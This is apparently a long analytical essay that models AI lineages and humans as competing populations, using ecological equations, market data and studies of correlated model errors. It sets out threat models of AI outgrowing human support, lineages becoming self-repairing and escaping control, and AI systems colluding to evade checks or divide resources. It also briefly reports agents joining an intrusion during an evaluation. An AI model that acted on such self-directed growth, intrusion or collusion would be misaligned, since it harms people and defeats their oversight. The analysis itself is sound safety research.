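The number of AI lineages depends on how one defines a lineage. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks the main open language models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counts the developers whose models companies can buy access to through the marketplace OpenRouter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists the models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, roughly half its estimate for GPT-4.

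| What one counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All models on Hugging Face | 1.86 million | 2025 |
| Main open language models | about 1,500 | March 2026 |
| Developers with models on OpenRouter | 85 | December 2025 |
| Developers of the main open language models | about two dozen | March 2026 |
| Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | 12 | mid-2025 |

There are probably dozens or low hundreds of AI lineages by Lo and Zhao's definition. The number on OpenRouter, counted by developer, rose from 43 to 85 during 2025.

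These lineages differ greatly in abundance. Lambert and Brand report that 69% of the new models derived from the main open models in February 2026 were based on a Qwen model, up from 1% in January 2024. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), downloads of open models became less concentrated for some years, then more concentrated again in 2025. Dominance can also end quickly. Meta's models handled 37% of the open-model use that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later none of them was among the ten most used. The behaviour of a few dominant families could therefore matter more to people than the total number of lineages, but it may be hard to predict which families will dominate.

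### Likeness between lineages

The more similar lineages are in their effects on people, the fewer independent rivals they amount to. If the effects of any two lineages had a correlation of 0.1, fifty lineages would average out only as well as eight or nine independent ones, and no number of lineages would do better than ten independent ones.

Researchers have not measured that correlation, but they have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as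 did accurate models from different developers.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that some questions are hard enough that even unrelated models would fail on them together. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they note that difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models are alike, the calculation attributes their shared mistakes to the questions. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and looked alike only after they added other developers' models. The same data could therefore mean that the models are independent or that nearly all of them are alike.

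Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how alike each pair of models was by compressing their answers together, since texts that share patterns compress better. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and scored shared mistakes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The most alike pairs scored 0.17 and the least alike 0.09, which is still above chance. The relationship is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22) but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

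Jiang and colleagues' 2025 claim that models' open-ended answers are converging is similarly disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that they compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which are bound to be less similar. A fairer baseline is answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Pairs of model answers still passed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as pairs in that baseline, so some similarity remains.

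Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Five or six independent firms would have left out about as many. Part of the models' agreement may be justified, since good judges would also agree about a poor applicant.

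### What the lineages compete for

AI lineages compete for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, as of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A chip that is running one developer's model cannot run another's at the same moment. For chips alone, the coefficient between two lineages is therefore 1 by definition (see the first section). But the relationship is not purely competitive, because Google earns money by renting chips to developers whose models compete with its own.

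The lineages also compete for electricity. Demirer and colleagues point out that the computing power a provider can offer depends on its processors and on the energy needed to run them. Where a local grid has no spare capacity, a data centre that serves one developer leaves less power for the others.

Competition for capital is harder to observe. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares how share prices moved after two Chinese model releases. After one of them, the sharpest losses fell on other Chinese AI labs, not on American chipmakers or model developers. Investors apparently expected the new model to hurt its most similar rivals most, as an ecologist would expect of species with overlapping niches. But this is a single event, and share prices reflect expectations.

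The evidence on users suggests weak competition between developers. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took demand mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other developers' models. When Google released Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, use of the other models did not immediately fall. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reaches the same general conclusion, but it relies on the same research.

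This may understate the competition, because the market was growing fast. Fradkin (2025) reports in a preliminary version of *Demand for LLMs* that daily use on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens (words or parts of words) between January and April 2025. A competitor can slow a population's growth without making it shrink. For example, if a rival's release caused a developer's use to double instead of triple, there would be no decline to observe. Lasting shifts between developers also occurred. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

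Lineages therefore seem to compete strongly for chips and power, but perhaps only weakly for users. This affects the test from the worked calculation, which compares a lineage's effect on people with its effect on other lineages. While chips are scarce, a new lineage mostly takes computing power from the others, and the total hardly grows. If chips became plentiful, the limit would be the number of users, and lineages with different users could all expand.

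### Seven agents and a scarce resource

Experimenters can also make AI agents compete directly. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gave seven agents a shared resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on six small language models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), with one model used twice. In each of 500 rounds, each agent received the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and its model predicted the next number. Software outside the agent converted this prediction into a probability that the agent would try to use the resource. A setting called the disposition determined how far the agent followed its model's prediction or did the opposite.

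If there was room for all the agents that tried, each of them gained a point and each agent that held back lost one. If too many tried, which Johnson calls an overload, the scoring was reversed. In some versions the agents adjusted their dispositions as they learned. In the most elaborate version they also formed groups with agents of similar disposition. Johnson repeated each setting 20 times.

When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the elaborate versions overloaded it more often than a baseline in which each agent tried to use it at random. When it had room for more than about 60% of them, the elaborate versions almost never overloaded it. When it had room for only one agent, the agents that formed groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. If each agent had instead tried with a probability of one in seven, they would have overloaded it in 26% of rounds.

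With 15 agents and six places, grouping also reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points compared with agents that learned separately, because groups of limited size cannot all rush in at once. With ten places, grouping increased overloads by 8.9 points.

The comparison favours the baseline because it uses the ratio of places to agents, which the agents do not know. Johnson's suggestion that cheap, identical software is best when a resource is scarce would hold only if that software had the right ratio built in. The scoring also makes some agents look more successful than they were. With one place, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds, and Johnson describes them as profiting from the collective failure. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, so nearly all of these wins must have come from not trying to use it.

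In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models and told each agent the capacity and the number of agents. In 43 runs, three or four agents competed for one or two places. The larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Random tries at the right rate would overload it in 26% to 31% of rounds in the settings for which the paper gives figures. The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, so size may not be the cause. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested.

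No agent in either experiment multiplied or died out, so neither provides a competition coefficient. The experiments do show that competition between agents from different developers does not necessarily limit their use of a shared resource. The overloads would harm people who depended on the same resource, and the Lotka–Volterra equations do not include that harm.

### Competition with people

People and AI systems both use memory chips, so when factories cannot keep up with demand, AI developers' purchases make phones and computers more expensive.

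Households and data centres on the same grid also draw on one supply of electricity, so a large new data centre can raise prices for everyone until power companies add capacity.

Such price rises are hard to convert into a competition coefficient. The coefficient a_hj measures an effect on the number of people, and a more expensive phone makes its buyer poorer without reducing the population. Supply can also grow, since high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Prices also reflect the combined demand of all AI lineages. If one developer closed, others would probably buy its share of the memory, so a single lineage's effect on phone prices could be close to zero while chips remain scarce.

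AI also adds to what people can use. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of access to models as capable as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. They cite an estimate that companies' spending on such access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Companies spend this money because they expect to gain more than they spend, mostly from uses such as programming, translation and marketing. Lo and Zhao mention that AI could also provide services such as public health and the upkeep of infrastructure, which could raise the number of people the world can support. However, the gains and losses may fall on different people, since someone who can no longer afford a phone gets little from cheaper software development.

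### How fast the lineages change

Lo and Zhao's figure of 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation assumes that a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. The market data are consistent with this pace. In Demirer and colleagues' data, none of the ten most-used models in late 2025 had existed ten months earlier. In the three launches that Fradkin studied, the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks.

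A generation in this sense is the replacement of one model by another, which is a poor measure of how fast the number of instances grows. Spending on computing power is a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months. The human population, growing by a little under 1% a year, would take around 80 years to double.

### Signs, sizes and human decisions

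The best understood coefficient in the model is the effect of one AI lineage on another. This effect is harmful where lineages share chips and power, and newer models clearly displace older ones in the same family. Competition for users between developers has been too weak for these studies to detect reliably. People currently help lineages by building data centres, paying for models and repairing hardware. The evidence does not settle whether the effect of lineages on people, which matters most here, is positive or negative. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects in the model's units.

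A deeper problem is that today's abundances mostly reflect human choices. Lo and Zhao note that people still have considerable influence over which AI systems are deployed, funded and replicated. Anthropic's spending grows fourfold because its managers and investors choose to increase it, and an old Sonnet model may lose users partly because the company wants them to move to the new one. Similarly, the number of cattle in a country depends on farmers and the demand for beef, so an ecologist could not use it to predict how cattle would fare against deer in the wild.

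Human control of AI is incomplete. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. This falls far short of a lineage obtaining its own chips and power, but if a lineage could do that, coefficients estimated from today's market might no longer apply to it.

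## Growth models of humans and AI together

In a competition matrix, the effect of each AI lineage on people is a fixed number. But people decide which AI systems to fund, restart and repair, so how a lineage treats people can affect how fast it grows, and its behaviour may change as a result. A few researchers have modelled some of this feedback. In the most detailed model, Lo and Zhao ask how much helpful behaviour natural selection would produce among AI lineages, and whether it would be enough to keep the human population from shrinking.

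### Why helping people could pay

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance either spends all its resources on copying itself or gives up a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. Occasionally, with probability p in each AI generation, a shared failure such as faulty weights, a hardware shortage or a coordinated shutdown hits every instance at once. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

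Suppose failures occur in 5% of generations, and people restore every helpful instance and no others. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves two successors and a helpful one leaves 1.8, so c is 0.1. The table shows how fast a lineage grows for different shares of helpful instances.

| Helpful share | Growth factor after a failure | Growth factor in a normal generation | Long-run growth factor |
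|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.98 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.90 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.75 |

The lineage with no helpful instances grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. Helpful instances slow growth but protect against failures, and the best share here is 50%. After 100 generations, the lineage with half its instances helpful would typically be about five times as large as the one with all its instances helpful.

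Lo and Zhao derive the growth-maximizing share for the general case:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0, f* is 0, and if it is above 1, f* is 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the cost of helping. The second term is the loss from poor targeting, because people also restore some instances that did not help them. In the third term, h_H is the number of successors an instance gets from human restoration after a failure, and h_A is the number the instance can secure without people. A lineage gains less from helping when it is better able to repair itself.

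In the example, people must restore the right kind of instance more than 74% of the time for any helpfulness to evolve, even if the lineage cannot repair itself. The formula also assumes that instances act independently. If all instances of a lineage act together, mixing gives no protection, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none.

A lineage could also use part of its resources to repair itself. Selection then favours either helpfulness or self-repair, whichever protects against failure with less loss of growth, and the switch is abrupt. If s is 0.95, c is 0.1 and h_H is 1, helpfulness disappears once self-repair adds more than 0.09 successors per instance after a failure for each 1% of growth given up.

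People can also reward helpful instances in normal times, for example with data, hardware or capital. If the reward is large enough, helping is the better choice in every generation and f* is 1, however rare failures are. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a reward of 12.5% of an instance's normal growth is enough.

### How much help people need

Lo and Zhao describe human growth per human generation with a separate equation:

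human growth rate = γ_H + Λ(ν) [f β₊ − (1 − f) β₋]

Here γ_H is the rate at which people would grow without AI, and f is the share of AI instances that are helpful. The benefit of helpful activity is β₊ and the harm of self-directed activity is β₋. Both are multiplied by the exposure Λ, which rises from zero towards a limit Λ∞ as the number of AI instances per person, ν, increases.

Setting human growth to zero at the highest possible exposure gives the helpful share that people need:

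f_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ∞)/(β₊ + β₋)

The numerator is the harm β₋ that a completely self-directed AI population would do, minus the part that people's own growth can absorb. That part is γ_H/Λ∞, the growth per unit of exposure, and it is zero if exposure has no limit. The denominator is the gain from making the whole AI population helpful, which removes the harm β₋ and adds the benefit β₊.

If γ_H is 0.2 (growth of about 22% per human generation), Λ∞ is 1, and β₊ and β₋ are both 0.5, the required share is (0.5 − 0.2)/1, or 30%. If self-directed activity were twice as harmful, the share would be (1 − 0.2)/1.5, or 53%.

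How well the lineages can repair themselves partly determines whether the growth-maximizing share reaches 30%. The next table keeps p and c the same and sets s to 0.9.

| Self-repair relative to human repair (h_A/h_H) | Growth-maximizing helpful share | Human growth per generation once AI is very abundant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32% | +2% |
| 0.10 | 26% | −4% |
| 0.20 | 14% | −14% |
| 0.35 | 0% | −26% |

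In the two middle rows, natural selection favours some helpfulness, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

Lo and Zhao prove that both populations grow without limit if f* is above f_req, and that the human population falls to zero if f* is below it. The proof requires that AI could outgrow people without their help, meaning M γ_A > γ_H, where γ_A is the growth rate per AI generation of a self-directed lineage that nobody restores and M is the number of AI generations in a human generation. Under this condition, AI becomes ever more abundant relative to people, so exposure approaches its limit. Without it, AI might remain too scarce for a low helpful share to matter much.

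A lineage that leaves 1.5 successors in a normal generation and 0.5 after a failure has a γ_A of 0.35. With M at 50, it easily meets the condition, because it would multiply about 40 million-fold in one human generation, which no supply of chips could support. The model has no carrying capacity for either population, so "coexistence" in the theorem means that both grow forever. In the Lotka–Volterra calculation with identical lineages, by contrast, AI stops growing at a total T, and people can survive even harmful lineages if T is small enough.

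The other main difference from a competition matrix is that the effect of AI on people can change sign, which happens at f = 0.5 in the example.

The theorem also assumes that AI has already reached its growth-maximizing share, which could take a long time. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao let people enforce helpfulness and then removed the controls. With 50 AI generations to a human generation, the average helpful share over the first human generation was at least 87%. The share eventually fell to 48%, 20% or 38%, depending on the parameters, and the median time to come close to these values was 12 to 45 human generations. People could therefore see mostly helpful AI for centuries while the helpful share fell towards a level too low for them to survive.

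### Shared benefits and scarce support

Competition between lineages matters in this model because helping slows only the helpful lineage's growth, while all lineages share many of the benefits. If helpful AI makes the human population larger or more capable, people can build more data centres, which self-directed lineages can also use. Lo and Zhao show that when people restore every instance with the same probability and give no rewards, f* is zero, however much the lineages depend on people. In such an environment, the ratio of a fully helpful lineage with c = 0.05 to a self-directed rival would fall to about 8% of its initial value in 50 AI generations. A lineage without rivals would keep all the benefits of a larger human population, although less helpful variants could still arise within it.

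People face the same problem, because checking how AI systems behave and supporting only the helpful ones takes effort, while everyone gains if more AI is helpful. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who make the effort have fewer descendants than those who don't, and they eventually disappear unless they receive enough of the benefit themselves. Even then, this selective support can die out if too few people practice it at the start. Laws or institutions that spread the effort among more people could change this, but the model does not include them.

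An AI population can also outgrow human support. Suppose that people can restore only a fixed total number of instances after a failure. Each instance's chance of being restored by people then falls as AI becomes more abundant, while its ability to repair itself stays the same. With p at 0.05, c at 0.1 and s at 0.98, helpfulness disappears once the AI population's total capacity for self-repair reaches about 49% of people's total capacity to restore it. If the AI population can also keep growing without human help, this loss is permanent. If in addition f_req is positive and M γ_A exceeds γ_H, the human population falls to zero.

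This dilution depends on the total number of instances, so the number of lineages matters only if it raises that total. In the worked calculation with identical lineages, many lineages together are at most 1/a times as abundant as one alone, where a is the competition coefficient between lineages. With a coefficient of 0.5, human support per instance would fall by at most half. If the lineages competed only for computing power, the coefficient would be 1 and adding lineages would not dilute support. Dilution also depends on the type of repair, because a software fix can serve every instance that runs the same software, while a replacement chip serves only one user.

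Lo and Zhao assume that all AI instances fail in the same way at the same time. Lineages with different weights and suppliers would often fail separately, and rivals could then take over a failed lineage's customers and chips before people restored it. Prompt restoration might then be worth more to a lineage, which would strengthen its incentive to help people, but people would also need the failed lineage less. The model does not show which effect would be larger.

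### Starting points, luck and dependence

Because human restoration capacity may depend on how many people there are, Lo and Zhao also simulated a version in which capacity rises in proportion to the human population. In this version, a growing population makes helpfulness more valuable to AI, which helps the population grow further, while a shrinking population has the opposite effect. With the simulation's parameters, the helpful share exceeds the required 32% once people can restore nearly six times as many instances as AI can restore by itself.

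Whether the helpful share reaches the required level in time depends on luck. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back, and the helpful share passed the required level in the fourth generation. In another run with the same starting conditions, only one early failure occurred, so AI grew faster. Its harm outweighed people's own growth before the helpful share was high enough, and the human population declined towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 runs with random sequences of failures, the helpful share reached the required level within ten human generations, after which human growth in the model stays positive.

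Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, found a similar split, but without any role for chance. The simulation follows human viability, the development of AI, the strength of governance, and conflict. Chakraborty started it from 1,225 combinations of AI development and governance:

| Outcome | Share of starting points |
|---|---|
| People and AI both do well | 52.5% |
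| AI dominates | 40.5% |
| Both remain at a level of low benefit | 7.0% |

The initial level of AI development mattered most. If it was low or moderate, most starting points led to coexistence, whatever the initial strength of governance. Chakraborty's figure is close to Lo and Zhao's 52% only by coincidence. Theirs is the share of runs from a single starting point that turned out well by chance, while Chakraborty's is the share of a grid of starting points and would change if the grid covered a different range.

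Governance in this model worked best at moderate strength. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome, coexistence scored 0.99 in the main case, 0.32 without governance, and 0.35 when governance was so strong that it held back useful AI development.

Chakraborty also proves a result for a larger set of equations, in which each person and AI agent has a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy. If self-regulation, governance and the penalty on conflict together outweigh the benefits that people and AI give each other, the system has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Mutual benefit is destabilizing here, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations, where strong mutualists grow without limit.

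The proof establishes less about coexistence than it may seem to. It assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises a score for safety, usefulness and low conflict, so much of the cooperation is assumed from the start. Its equations also give people and AI agents equal effects on each other, so neither can gain at the other's expense, as a predator does. Any resting point counts as a "coexistence equilibrium", even if some of its values are negative. Only a simplified version with further assumptions rules out negative values, so in general the proof establishes stability but not feasibility. The proof's conditions imply a single outcome, but the simulated case has three, so it cannot meet them.

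AI's dependence on people for repair gives people some protection in Lo and Zhao's model. If AI lineages cannot repair themselves, and people's capacity to restore AI falls to zero as the human population does, AI cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer instances, each failure reduces the AI population more, and the harm to people fades. In a simulated example, the helpful share stayed at 20%, below the required level. The human population declined, AI collapsed, and people recovered, after which AI began to grow again. If cooperating agents need a minimum population to grow, as in *Ecology of AI Agents*, AI might not recover.

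The result rules out a permanent decline to zero, but the human population could still become small enough to die out by chance. The protection also disappears if AI learns to repair itself while people are declining.

### Land and energy in fixed supply

Lo and Zhao leave out the scarce resources on which a competition matrix is usually based. The economist Anton Korinek put them at the centre of an earlier model. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), people and machines both absorb resources, supply labour, and multiply or decline depending on how much they absorb. As Korinek puts it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". Some inputs, such as land, exist only in a fixed amount T. In the simplest version, total output is

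Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the land.

Suppose α is one half, a person and a machine need the same upkeep, and the land supports 100 people without machines. The table shows how many people the land can support if they own all of it.

| Productivity of a machine relative to a person | Largest number of people | Share of a person's upkeep covered by wages |
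|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 133 | 25% |
| 16 | 427 | 6% |

In the first row, the human population is largest with no machines, because each machine would use up more than it adds. Once machines are more than twice as productive as people, having some machines allows more people to live, but people then depend increasingly on income from land. A machine that does four times as much work as a person for the same upkeep pushes a person's wage down to a quarter of that upkeep, so people living on wages alone would die out. If machines controlled all the land, it could support 400 machines and no people at a productivity of 4.

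The effect of machines on people can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the machines' productivity and on who owns the land, neither of which appears in a competition matrix. Korinek proves that as machines become more productive, human wages and numbers fall to zero in the long run unless one of three conditions holds: people keep control of all resources beyond what machines need for upkeep, machines have no use for the scarce inputs that people's goods require, or human labour is essential for something that machines need. The last condition resembles the dependence in Lo and Zhao's model.

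*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) proposes guaranteeing a subsistence income, reserving property rights for people, and steering technical progress. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by Korinek and Stiglitz, adds that under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate those who would otherwise lose. These remedies all require people to keep enough power to enforce them.

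Korinek's simple example contains only one kind of machine, but one can extend it to several AI lineages that do interchangeable work. The lineage with the highest output per unit of upkeep would multiply until the pay for that work just covered its own upkeep. The pay would then be too low for the others, and they would disappear unless they had other income. This is the same outcome as for lineages that compete only for computing power. It also means that the most efficient lineage would set people's wages, however many rivals it had. Lineages that did different kinds of work could coexist, and people would compete with the best lineage in each kind.

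### Assumed and fitted numbers

Lo and Zhao tested how often selection would favour enough helpfulness by drawing 400,000 random sets of parameters. Failures occurred in 0.1% to 5% of generations, the cost of helping ranged from 2% to 50%, and the required share ranged from 10% to 90%. They also assumed that AI could not repair itself, which favours people. The growth-maximizing share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of cases, mainly because it cannot be higher than the failure rate divided by the cost of helping when people offer no normal rewards. For example, if failures occur in 1% of generations and helping costs 10%, at most 10% of instances will be helpful.

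Other assumptions give very different results. Changing any one of four ranges in people's favour raised the figure to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%. A reward of 20% of normal growth raised it from 2.4% to 36.4%. None of these figures is a probability of human survival, because nobody knows which ranges are realistic. Chakraborty's parameters are also illustrative. In that model, whether people and AI coexisted depended most on the strength of the benefits they give each other, which nobody has measured either.

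Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, instead fitted Lotka–Volterra equations to economic data from China for 2016 to 2023. They paired AI capital, measured by the size of the AI market, first with investment in physical capital and then with labour, measured by the total wages of urban employees. In both pairs, AI was the "prey": it raised physical investment and wages, and each slightly slowed AI's growth. Both equilibria were stable. Wang and Hu attribute this to Chinese policy, although their equations contain no measure of policy.

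Converted into carrying capacities and competition coefficients, their estimates are as follows. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| | AI with physical capital | AI with labour |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying capacity of AI alone | 553 | 3,968 |
| Effect of the partner on AI | 0.007 | 0.086 |
| Effect of AI on the partner | −62 | −107 |
| AI at equilibrium | 198 | 187 |

The carrying capacity of AI alone should be the same in both columns, but it differs sevenfold. The equilibria are below the 214 billion yuan that AI had reached in 2023, so the equations predict that AI would shrink. The fitted growth rates imply that AI capital could multiply 47-fold in a year when scarce, and physical investment 139-fold. In the data, AI at most doubled in a year, and physical investment grew by at most about 6%.

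The method probably explains much of this. Eight annual values give only seven year-to-year changes to fit each equation. Wang and Hu also fitted the equations without the constant term that determines the growth rate, then calculated that term from the remaining errors. Since wages and AI investment both rose throughout the period, the fit cannot easily separate the effect of AI from that of general economic growth.

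Wang and Hu conclude from a sensitivity analysis that AI's effect on labour largely determines the equilibrium level of wages. But in their equations, the coefficient that accounts for about 62% of the variation is the effect of labour on AI. This is expected in a predator–prey model, where the predator grows until it stops its prey from growing.

These effects are between sums of money, so even accurate values would not show how AI affects the number of people. The data also combine all AI companies into one total, which hides any competition between lineages. Wang and Hu leave a model that combines AI, physical capital and labour to future research. They could not build one just by combining their two sets of estimates, because it would need a single carrying capacity for AI and an estimate of how physical capital and labour affect each other.

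## Arguments about whether rivalry among AI systems protects people

Wang and Hu's data combine all AI companies into one total. Much of the public debate also treats AI as a single power that will either serve people or overthrow them. Other writers think the number of separate AI systems matters a great deal, and several of them see rivalry between systems as people's best protection.

### The case for many rivals

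David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, argues from history that people have restrained the powerful by making them compete under rules, in markets, democracy, science, courts and sport. *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026) proposes the same for machines, with AI systems diverse enough "to check on each other and hold each other accountable". Brin points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that people already set lawyers against each other on their own behalf.

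Brin (2023) does not expect rivalry among AI systems to arise by itself. He argues that the top systems need separate identities, because systems that one corporation controls cannot be rivals, and he agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees. He also admits that it may be hard to keep the parts of AI systems separate enough for them to compete sincerely.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on the design of one very powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, where it comes from checks and balances among many. Naam argues that a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. A reader commenting on the essay objects that diversity isn't automatically good, citing a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

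Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, adds that a world of many AI systems lets people learn from failure. If the first powerful AI turns out badly, its developers can correct the mistake in the second or third, whereas a single AI that controls everything would have to be right the first time.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a numerical version of the argument in *The Polarity Problem*. They suppose that each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about 10% of them will share human values, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that having many such AIs is safer than having one.

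The equations from the worked calculation support this only in some cases. Suppose people and every lineage have a carrying capacity of 100, nine lineages in ten are harmful, and friendly ones have no effect on people. The next table compares one lineage with a very large number of equally abundant ones.

| Effect of a harmful lineage on people (b) | One lineage | Many lineages, competing fully (a = 1) | Many lineages, competing less (a = 0.5) |
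|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | People survive | People survive | People survive |
| 0.8 | People survive | People survive | People die out |
| 1.05 | 10% chance of survival | People survive | People die out |
| 1.2 | 10% chance of survival | People die out | People die out |

With many lineages, the outcome depends less on chance and falls closer to the average. This benefits people only in the case shown in the third row, and only if the lineages compete fully with each other.

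The table leaves out the help that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect from friendly systems, which might restrain harmful ones on purpose. With nine harmful lineages (b = 0.6), one friendly lineage, and an effect of 0.5 between any two, the load on people is 98, just low enough for them to recover from rarity. If the friendly lineage instead holds back each harmful one with a coefficient of 0.8, the load falls to 77. A friendly minority can therefore make a large difference if it is unusually effective against the others.

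Rivals could also contain a newcomer. Beren argues that if defence is at least as easy as attack, a sufficiently large majority of friendly AI systems could contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals. In the equations, a rogue lineage with the same carrying capacity as the established ones can always enter if they compete with it only as strongly as with each other, at 0.5. To keep it out, they have to treat it worse than they treat one another:

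| Established lineages | Smallest effect on the rogue that keeps it out | Load on people if each has b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 55 |

A community with more established lineages excludes newcomers more easily because its total abundance is higher, but that abundance also adds to the load on people. The trade is good for people if the established lineages do them little harm.

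### Whether one system would win first

Rivals can protect people only if several survive. In the simplest model that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build, the first powerful AI prepares an attack on its competitors while the second, which starts later, prepares a defence. The first eliminates the second if

attack time < lag + defence time

In one of their examples, an attack takes about 30 units of time, a defence takes 3, and the second AI lags by 15. The chance that only one survives is then about 0.3%. If an attack takes 6 units and the lag is 60, a single survivor is almost certain. They provisionally consider it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag is longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner, so under their model, the outcome they think more dangerous is the more likely one.

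Beren expects several AI systems to survive. Training a successor model now takes three to six months, so a developer with a six-month lead could complete only one or two rounds of improvement before others caught up. A leader that can beat any one rival may still lose to a coalition, as often happens in strategy games with several human players. But Beren also notes that if growth compounds quickly enough, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

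The two analyses differ most on cyberattack. Beren thinks the balance generally favours defence, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it favours attack when both sides invest little. If a program has 100 equally obscure flaws and each side finds one, there is a 1% chance that they found the same one. If the defender finds and repairs 95, there is a 95% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. The balance may therefore shift towards defence as spending rises, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge.

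### Bargains between AI systems

AI systems that survive a rivalry may prefer a deal to a stalemate. Beren suggests that powerful systems could agree to divide resources according to their relative power. People's share would then also be proportional to their power, and might be close to nothing.

Advocates of using AI systems to check each other reply that collusion is avoidable. Collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, and harder still if they have different training, opposed tasks and few ways to communicate. If a deception requires twenty systems to keep quiet, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, it goes unexposed only about 12% of the time. Sceptics answer that highly capable systems could predict one another's choices and see that they all gain by cooperating, while people could not follow the reasoning well enough to join in.

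The figure of 12% also assumes that the AI systems are independent of one another. Copies of one model would not be, and models from different developers may have more in common than their developers intend. The safeguards are easiest to apply where people assign the tasks and control communication between the systems. AI lineages that trade, negotiate and write software for one another in an open economy would have many more opportunities to coordinate.

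A deal among AI lineages can harm people even if no lineage treats them any worse. Suppose ten lineages have an effect of 0.5 on one another and 0.4 on people. The load on people is 73, and about 29 of a possible 100 survive. If the lineages agree to stop undercutting and sabotaging each other, and this lowers the effect between them to 0.3, each lineage grows, the load rises to 108, and people die out. If a fixed supply of chips were the only limit on the lineages, a deal to divide the chips would not change their total or the load on people.

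A truce would also undo the protection in the earlier example, where lineage B held back the more harmful lineage A. If the truce reduced the coefficient between them from 0.8 to 0.2, the load on people would rise from 72 to 108.

### Bystanders in a conflict

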